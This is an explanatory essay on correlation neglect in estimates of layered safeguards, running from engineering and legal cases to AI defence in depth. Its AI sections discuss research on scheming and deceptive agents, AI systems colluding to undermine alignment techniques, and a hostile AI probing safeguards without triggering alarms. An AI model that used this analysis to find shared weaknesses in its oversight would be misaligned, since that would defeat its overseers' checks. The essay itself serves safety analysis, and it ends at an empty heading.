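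Grossi (2025, *What are the odds?*) argues that a 50% chance of success is too generous for the last layer, oversight. The best tools for overseeing AI may be AI systems, which are of no use if nobody has given AI harmless goals. If half of that 50% depends on such tools, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once the third layer has failed, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4%. If a third depends on AI tools and another third on a successful ban, the chance of catastrophe is 10.4%. Grossi chose the 50% figures and the equal shares to represent ignorance, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

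A failed safeguard can also weaken the next one. In one of Grossi's scenarios, governments try to stop AI research, the research loses its funding, and someone builds a powerful system anyway. By then, the methods for controlling such systems are out of date. The chance that oversight works therefore depends both on whether anyone attempted a ban and on whether the ban failed.

His example also shows how strongly the number of layers affects the answer. Humanity might survive in some way that nobody has thought of, so a careful analyst could add a fifth layer for unknown possibilities. If that layer had a 50% chance of failing, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the analyst then split this layer into four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would fall to 0.39% without any new evidence about AI.

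### Careful wording is not enough

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI systems with harmful goals. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, 30% that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then disempower everyone, which multiply to 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones.

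Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so does not make it true. If ordinary training has failed, for example, the problem is probably harder than most people expected, which should also lower one's hopes for better methods. A 70% chance that those methods succeed might already allow for this, but readers can't tell from the number alone. Harms also objected that the five stages leave out people who deliberately misuse AI. Bentham's Bulldog had given that an 8% chance in a separate estimate, about three times the 2.6% he got from the whole chain. He never meant the 2.6% to include misuse, but a reader who took it for the total risk from AI would greatly underestimate that risk.

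### Why both catastrophe and success can look too unlikely

Weak conditioning and cautious probabilities shrink the product, so whichever outcome the forecaster splits into stages looks too unlikely. The same habits can therefore make catastrophe look too unlikely when the forecaster lists the things that must go wrong for it to happen, or too likely when the forecaster lists the things that must go right to avoid it.

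Soares used this symmetry against Carlsmith. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. A forecaster who wanted to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which implies a 22.5% chance of survival. The same person could use Carlsmith's six premises to estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe. The two estimates should add up to about 100%, but their sum is 27.5%.

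To guard against bias, Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this is the same calculation reversed, so it had to give the same answer. A chain of things that must all go right would be a more independent check. Carlsmith found Soares's example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. The chain would then leave out some routes to survival, just as his own leaves out some routes to catastrophe.

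Harms, who is very worried about AI, gives another example in which multiplying probabilities makes the danger look too great. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive each of them. Someone who knows little about any particular year might put the chance of surviving it at 99%, but multiplying that figure across a hundred years gives only a 37% chance of survival. Surviving the first fifty years would be good evidence that the systems were safe, so the probabilities for later years, given that survival, should be much closer to 100%.

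Forecasters can make the opposite error when they list alternative routes to an outcome and add up their probabilities. If there are ten routes to a disaster and each has a 1% chance, the total is at most 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any route less than 5% will get 50%. Adding also double-counts cases in which two routes occur together. Some people call this error the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. It is harder to spot because people who argue that disaster could come in many ways seldom write down a probability for each one.

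## Do engineers and other experts make the same mistake?

Engineers who assess safety work with failure probabilities for a living, but whether this helps them avoid the mistakes that students and forecasters make depends partly on what experience can teach them. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) reviews the psychology of expert judgment for people who assess software and other critical products. Strigini found good reason to trust experts when they use well-practised methods, such as predicting how a circuit will behave from its diagram. Experts are also fairly good at spotting design flaws, because people easily recognise patterns they have seen before. He found no such reason to trust their intuition about the probabilities of rare events or about how different factors are correlated.

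Learning to judge probabilities takes many examples and reliable feedback on how each one turned out. Weather forecasters have both, and their employers score their forecasts, which probably explains why their stated probabilities match events so well. People who approve backup systems get almost no feedback about joint failure. Strigini imagines an expert who has approved twenty products, none of which has had an accident. Suppose the expert gave each product a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, when the true chance was 1 in 1,000. If the products were independent, there would still be a 98% chance of no accidents, so the expert would probably have a perfect record despite estimates that were a hundred times too low.

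Engineers can know well how often each part fails but have hardly any experience of how often parts fail together. Many engineers will see a pump fail if it does so once in a thousand starts, but two such pumps would fail together only once in a million starts if they were independent.

Experience in a field does not seem to stop people from being overconfident about it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would miss in only 1 of 128 such tests on average. But all seven engineers judged the same embankment, and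 Strigini notes that their predictions fell into two clusters, one on each side of the true height. Their errors were probably correlated, which makes the result weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 1 in 128 figure suggests.

### Causes missing from the diagram

Engineers often calculate failure probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. A common cause affects the calculated probability only if someone includes it in the tree.

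In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published a test of whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and one for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw the tree without three of the named branches, so they should have assigned those branches' failures to "all other problems". The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

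| Group | Branches left out | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | Correct figure for the shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The correct figures assume that people who saw the shortened tree would have agreed with those who saw the full one. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. In their data, the mechanics did a little better but still overlooked more than half of what was missing. They moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for students whose tree lacked the same branches. Only 29 mechanics took part, so this difference could be due to chance.

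A mechanic who forgets the ignition has left out a cause but assumed nothing about independence, so the mistake is not correlation neglect. But when the missing cause is a common cause, the calculation gives the same wrong answer as if the analyst had assumed independence. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An analyst whose fault tree left out that fire would have treated the five systems as independent.

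### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Researchers can test independence more directly in software, because they can run many programs on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to do the same job, and the system follows the majority of their answers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

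Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

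Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than one test in a thousand. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed the same test in about 127 of the million tests. In fact, this happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The results for individual pairs varied enormously. The table shows four pairs, each with one program from Virginia and one from Irvine.

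| Programs | Failures of the Virginia program | Failures of the Irvine program | Failures together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | 71 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 | 936 | 325 | 2.1 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 | 9,656 | 15 | 11.1 |

Every input that made program 8 fail also made program 20 fail, so program 20 would have been useless as a backup for it. All 71 inputs that made program 7 fail also made programs 12 and 14 fail, so the three together would have been no safer against joint failure than program 7 alone. By contrast, programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently, and 126 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university never failed together. Nobody could have told from the programs' individual failure rates which pairs were likely to fail together.

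About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, but comparing cosines can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

Professional programmers might have made more varied mistakes than students, but the program by the student with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with other programs. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other software. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described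 it inaccurately.

The experiment measured how programs fail, not what experts believe, but Knight and Leveson also report that specialists widely accepted the assumption of independence at the time. Some proposed testing two programs by running both on many inputs and treating every agreement as a correct answer, which would hide any mistake the programs shared. Another proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists, on the theory that voting would make up for poor quality. These proposals are better evidence of correlation neglect among experts than the shared failures are, although other researchers had already reported faults common to several programs.

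Experts can make this mistake without being too optimistic about any single program. Twenty-one of the students estimated how reliable their own program was. Their answers ranged from 75% to 100%, and most of the programs were more reliable than the students thought.

### Losing every backup at once

Aircraft designers rely heavily on backups, and Downer describes how sure the industry was that some sets of backups could not all fail together. When volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982, the industry was teaching pilots to treat signs of such a failure as an instrument fault. Nobody had considered that ash could stop every engine. The engines restarted after the plane left the cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

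In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems the pilots needed to control the plane. Each system had its own backup pumps, with power sources of different designs. The industry had argued that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that the failure mode would not occur". The other two engines still gave enough thrust to keep flying. The crew steered a little by varying the engines' power, and saved some of the passengers.

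The European rocket Ariane 5 had a backup guidance computer on its first flight in June 1996. The backup was identical to the main computer, so when the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, both shut down within milliseconds of each other. The rocket veered off course 39 seconds into the flight and broke up with four satellites on board.

These accidents are not equally strong evidence of correlation neglect. The 747's designers had missed a cause, much as the mechanics did, and engines of four different designs might well have failed in the same ash. The DC-10's designers considered flying fragments and tried to protect against them, but were far too confident that they had succeeded. Ariane's computers were deliberately identical. An identical backup protects against random hardware faults, which usually affect one computer at a time, but not against an error in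 the software that both run.

Accident reports are also a biased sample, because backups that work as planned attract little attention. Strigini warns that events look more predictable in hindsight than they were, and Downer acknowledges that aircraft in service are generally as safe as regulators predict.

Some engineers do think about how failures are related. Boeing argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four, because an engine failure can destroy the whole plane. Downer illustrates this with hypothetical, extremely unreliable engines that fail independently, each on one flight in ten. One in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. Otherwise, the plane can fly on a single engine.

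| Number of engines | At least one explodes | All fail without exploding | Plane lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.8% |
| Four | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.9% |

The extra engines almost rule out a total loss of power, but they nearly double the chance of an explosion. Someone who multiplied only the engines' chances of failing would miss the added explosion risk, even though the engines are independent.

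### A squared probability in court

Experts in other fields also multiply the probabilities of events that may be related. Sally Clark, an Englishwoman, lost one baby son in December 1996 and another in January 1998, and prosecutors charged her with murdering both. According to Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, a paediatrician testified that sudden unexplained infant death, or cot death, happened in about 1 in 8,500 families like hers. He multiplied this figure by itself and told the court that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her in 1999.

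The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called this approach "in general, statistically invalid". Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* reports that the society said the calculation would be valid only if cot deaths arose independently within families, which would need evidence. There was reason to doubt independence, because brothers share genes and a home, and either could put both at risk.

Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* describes another calculation, in which the chance of a first cot death is 1 in 1,300 and the chance of a second, given a first, is 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in 130,000, about 560 times the figure the jury heard. Only part of the difference comes from dependence, since the two calculations also use different rates for the first death. Keeping the paediatrician's 1 in 8,500 for the first death and using 1 in 100 for the second gives 1 in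 850,000, which is still 85 times the figure the jury heard.

Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Double infant murders are also extremely rare, so the jury needed to compare the two explanations. According to Solicitors Journal, the court later concluded that the paediatrician's figure had unduly influenced the jury. Clark's conviction was quashed in 2003, after she had spent three years in prison.

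The paediatrician was an expert on children's health, but the public objections to his calculation came from statisticians. Strigini recommends having specialists supply what they know about the problem and a statistician combine it. This would not help if the statistician assumed independence because nobody had mentioned a connection.

### Missing data and demanding rules

Experts may know that failures are related and still multiply the separate rates, because they have nothing better to use. Downer reports that the US aviation regulator requires every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of testing on one rig. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when the required reliability is this high, experiments cannot justify assuming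 that separate programs fail independently. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it. The same lack of data makes it hard to measure how strongly the failures are related.

Regulations can also give engineers a reason to multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Downer argues that regulators who demand numerical proof of safety almost force manufacturers to use backups, because multiplication yields numbers that no laboratory test could. An engineer might submit such a number without believing it. In practice, aviation regulators rely less on these numbers than on the safety record of earlier aircraft, and they require new designs to resemble those aircraft closely. They also assess pilots and maintenance separately from the aircraft, so the calculation can leave out failures linked by human error.

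Strigini adds more personal motives. Experts may lose prestige if they admit uncertainty, and those who know that a system could kill people may find it easier to believe that every remaining hazard is too unlikely to matter.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell engineers exactly how two components' failures are related and pay them for accurate estimates of joint failure. Engineers who had only lacked data should then answer correctly, while those who neglected correlation would still multiply the separate rates. Experiments of this kind on safety professionals are hard to find. In 1996 Strigini noted that researchers had observed very little of practitioners' behaviour first-hand, and that the few professions they had studied varied widely. The doctors who broke the conjunction rule when they ranked symptoms show that professionals can misjudge joint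 probabilities, but that error makes joint events look too likely, whereas neglecting a positive correlation makes them look too unlikely.

### How nuclear engineers allow for common causes

Nuclear risk analysts have a standard way to avoid assuming full independence. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause that also disables its backup. The engineer Karl Fleming proposed it in the 1970s. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then

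P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first part of the formula covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

In Downer's example, two parts each fail with probability 0.0001. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.00000001. If β is 10%, common causes alone make both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001, and independent failures that happen to coincide add only 0.0000000081. Joint failure is then about a thousand times more likely than it would be under independence. The backup reduces the chance of failure to about a tenth, rather than a ten-thousandth, of what it would be with one part. Even if β were only 1%, assuming independence would underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor of about a hundred.

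In this basic model, a common cause disables every component of the same kind, so a third one would add almost no protection. More detailed models use separate numbers for causes that disable two components and those that disable three. In the example with hard cases, where three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases, the basic model would need a β of about 36% to match the 3.7% joint failure rate.

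Analysts who use the formula have to enter a value for β, so they can't assume independence without writing down a zero that a reviewer can question. This may help for the same reason as the hint in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, which reduced neglect by making people think about where the messages came from. Analysts still have to estimate the right value. Nuclear operators and regulators can use records of common-cause failures that they collect from many plants. For new equipment, or for AI safeguards without such records, someone has to judge the value.

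Past records also can't include causes that have never occurred. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents. The reviewers were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, partly because it had too little data.

Engineers can also reduce dependence directly. Downer reports that after multiple engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same staff had checked all three engines and refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. This should make one person's mistake less likely to disable both engines, even if nobody can say how likely such a mistake is.

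## How could the error inflate AI researchers' estimates of stacked safeguards?

AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear operators share, yet several leading companies plan to rely on layers of safeguards. Foom, a science journalism website, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety documents that mention defence in depth.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and uses one filter to check each request and another to check each answer. Three teams each test one safeguard on a separate set of requests, and each finds a failure rate of 10%. An analyst multiplies the three rates and writes that 0.1% of harmful requests get through. But all three safeguards were trained on the same examples, which contain almost nothing about certain kinds of request. If those requests are like the hard cases described earlier, the true figure is 3.7%.

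Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes out what such a multiplication omits when one AI model writes software and another checks it:

P(flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer tends to make them. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the writer makes a flaw in 10% of tasks, and the checker misses 10% of the flaws that researchers plant but 40% of the writer's. Undetected flaws then remain in 4% of tasks, while multiplying the writer's flaw rate by the checker's miss rate on planted flaws gives 1%.

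### Where correlation neglect enters

The analyst's 0.1% could be the result of correlation neglect, but other faults would produce the same number.

| Did the analyst know about the shared examples? | Did the analyst see that they made joint failure more likely? | Reason for multiplying | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The separate tests gave no sign of a connection | Missing data |
| Yes | No | The three rates looked like three separate facts | Correlation neglect |
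| Yes | Yes | There was no figure for the overlap | Simplification |
| Yes | Yes | The company wanted to show that its product was safe | Motivated reasoning |

Missing data is a problem that arises during testing, because teams that use different requests can't see which ones would defeat all three safeguards. Correlation neglect occurs when someone combines the results and overlooks a connection they know about. The two can occur together, as when an analyst who knows nothing about the overlap reports 0.1% instead of a range.

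A wrong estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know how its author arrived at it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-documented example of simplification. It examines part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The claim there is that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more days, and switch the system off within one more.

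One of Barrett and colleagues' methods multiplies the confidence in each claim as though the claims were independent. They recognize that the claims may be connected, since the same staff and budget might support all three tasks. They still consider the method reasonable for rough estimates, because it needs less information than the alternatives and managers without technical training can check the arithmetic.

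They worry more about motivated reasoning, since developers who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. Their checklist for reviewers covers six cognitive biases, including overconfidence and groupthink but not correlation neglect, although a separate item is about connections with other systems.

### Ten reassuring papers

Researchers can also become too confident by counting related evidence several times, even if they never multiply failure rates. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

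Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the agent is not scheming and a 40% chance when it is. Ten reassuring papers would then lower the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each paper would have an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the agent is scheming. Ten reassuring papers would then lower the probability of scheming only to about 9%, and even a hundred would leave it at about 9%.

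Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI agents do more of the research. Agents that share training data and methods may make related mistakes, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare. Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique, but others may be invisible. Connections may also appear suddenly, for instance if a new agent learns a behaviour that many earlier papers had assumed was impossible. Nobody has yet measured how often these problems occur.

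### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

If researchers can't count joint failures, they can still ask which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai tried this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 preprint published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They compared seven techniques for alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend.

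Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they rated highest. AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with an AI system that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable system on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the system will outperform its supervisor.

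The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker systems, and the combined work trains a stronger system. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

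Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers don't use it.
- **Jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Deception:** systems learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together to undermine the technique.
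- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

The table shows which conditions they thought could defeat each technique.

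| Technique | Cost | Jumps | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
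| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai think this is because all three build on the same training process and assume that checking work is easier than doing it. A company that stacked them would have three layers that mostly fail in the same ways. Debate and representation engineering share only the generalisation problem, so combining them looks promising if developers can make them work together.

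So, as Dung and Mai argue, researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of existing ones. If the current safeguard fails in 10% of cases, adding a second that also fails in 10%, including 80% of the cases the first misses, lowers the joint failure rate to 8%. Adding one that fails in 30% of cases, independently of the first, lowers it to 3%. But even a fully independent barrier can fail too often or act too late, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection at underground physics experiments.

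Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning about how each technique works and drawing on earlier research. For example, they judged that AI systems could not collude to defeat human feedback, because it involves only one AI system. They did not run experiments or estimate probabilities, and they call the analysis exploratory.

A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Suppose the condition has a 10% chance of occurring, and three techniques fail independently of each other when it does. If each has a 90% chance of failing under the condition, the probability that the condition occurs and all three fail is 7.3%. If each has a 20% chance, that probability is 0.08%. The table would look the same in both cases, so it can show where to look for joint failure but not how likely it is.

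Some of the judgments also differ between the table and the text. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text it may be prone to both. The text also lists jumps in capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear. The analysis omits monitoring and safety testing, which might fail in different circumstances from training techniques, so failures could overlap less across a company's full set of safeguards than across these seven.

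Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. If so, researchers who are too optimistic about layers may never have studied how the layers' failures overlap, and their optimism would reflect a gap in knowledge as much as a bias.

### Different models, same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that AI models from rival companies have different weaknesses. They compared how 71 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on another.

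When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for each model's developer and, where known, its underlying design. Two models from the same company agreed more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and about seven on the second.

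These figures show which wrong answers models choose when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A hiring simulation comes closer to measuring joint failure. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real CVs, then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms chose applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections may have been correct, because the applicants may have been poorly qualified.

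Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes two harms from such overlap when a person consults an AI system. The system's advice adds less information even if the person accounts for the overlap, and a person who ignores it commits correlation neglect and also gives the advice too much weight.

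The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a vote among models can add little accuracy. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent errors, their majority answer would be right about 95% of the time.

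AI models also share mistakes when they write software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the same kind of entry test as the students' programs. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

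Changing the language or the AI system often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs consisted of two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the instructions required the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller.

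These researchers' results show that different names, makers and programming languages are poor evidence of independence, so anyone who relies on those differences will tend to underestimate how often systems fail together. None of the researchers asked people how much overlap they expected, so the results don't show how many AI researchers make this mistake. The tests also used exam questions, CVs and short programs, and the failures of safeguards could overlap more or less than the failures in those tests.

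### Why researchers might not be too optimistic

Layers can be worth having even when their failures overlap. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

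The Colombian results also look better if the models are treated as safeguards. Weaker models can outvote the best one, but in a stack of safeguards a single alarm can be enough to block something. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best model alone was wrong on 9.5%. A stack that worked this way could catch much more than its best layer, though it would also raise more false alarms.

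Many researchers acknowledge the problem. Darapaneni and colleagues present the product of the layers' miss rates as a figure that needs correcting when the layers aren't independent. Ghanem, Barrett and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues, and Dung and Mai also discuss dependence. But the experiments on false consensus showed that people who know the principle don't always apply it. People who write papers about dependence are also probably more alert to it than colleagues who have to produce a risk estimate on a tight deadline.

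Assuming independence can even make a safety case look too weak. In the seven-day shutdown example, Barrett and colleagues gave the three main claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these gives a 43% chance that all three hold. If the claims tend to be true together because one capable team is responsible for all of them, the chance could be as high as 60%.

Their full calculation includes four further claims about the reasoning and evidence, and gives an overall probability of only about 20%. To reach 95%, each of the seven claims would need a probability of about 99.3%. More thorough safety cases can look worse because each added claim lowers the product.

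Researchers who judge by intuition may also be too pessimistic about the stack itself if they average the failure rates, as many people did in the marble experiments.

A hostile AI system may also find it hard to defeat every layer at once. It may not know which safeguards it faces, and probing them could set off an alarm. Safeguards that limit what the system can do make it easier for the others to contain. However, this makes the other safeguards depend on those limits. If the limits fail, the others must contain a stronger system, so they are more likely to fail too.

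### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tested AI researchers for correlation neglect. The closest is a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which covered their beliefs about AI risk, their knowledge of safety research and the arguments that changed their minds. It was not designed to test how they combine related probabilities.

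The claim that correlation neglect inflates AI researchers' estimates is therefore extrapolated from experiments on other people, mostly students and online participants. AI researchers usually know more mathematics than those participants did, but less about how their pieces of evidence are related to each other.

Some experts have estimated risk under stacked safeguards, but their estimates don't show how they combined the safeguards' effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required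 sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

By these medians, the two safeguards together remove about 89% of the added risk. Experts would reach that figure if they thought each safeguard stopped two-thirds of the risk and multiplied as if the failures were independent, or if they thought one safeguard stopped 89% and the other added nothing. The institute's summary gives only the combined effect, so we can't tell whether the experts allowed for people who might get past both.

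## How could the error inflate policymakers' confidence?

Policymakers mostly see conclusions and seldom see the failure rates of separate safeguards, so they have fewer chances than analysts to multiply those rates wrongly. They are more likely to count related assurances as independent evidence. For example, a minister might do this after a company declares its AI model safe, an outside reviewer agrees, and officials summarise both judgments.

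### Three assurances from one set of tests

Suppose the minister starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. She then reads a developer's report, an outside review and an official summary, each of which favours "safe" by 3 to 1. This means she would be three times as likely to receive such a document if the model were safe as if it were not. If the documents' errors are independent, she can multiply the ratios:

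3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 amount to a 96% chance that the model is safe.

Now suppose all three documents rest on the same tests, which the model would pass with probability 90% if it were safe and 30% if it were not. The tests alone give odds of 3 to 1 that the model is safe. The reviewer might still catch a mistake in the developer's reasoning. Suppose that, once the model has passed the tests, she approves the report 95% of the time if the model is safe and 90% of the time if it is not. Her approval then multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. The officials who summarise the two documents add no evidence, so the odds end at about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance of safety. The remaining 24% chance that the model is unsafe is almost seven times the 3.6% that the minister would get by assuming independence.

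A reviewer who ran new tests, as good as the first and with independent errors, would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. An outside review can therefore add almost no evidence, or as much as the developer's own tests did, and the minister can't tell which from the reviewer's verdict. The experiments on the illusion of consensus suggest that readers may not ask which kind of review they have.

### What outside reviewers relied on in 2026

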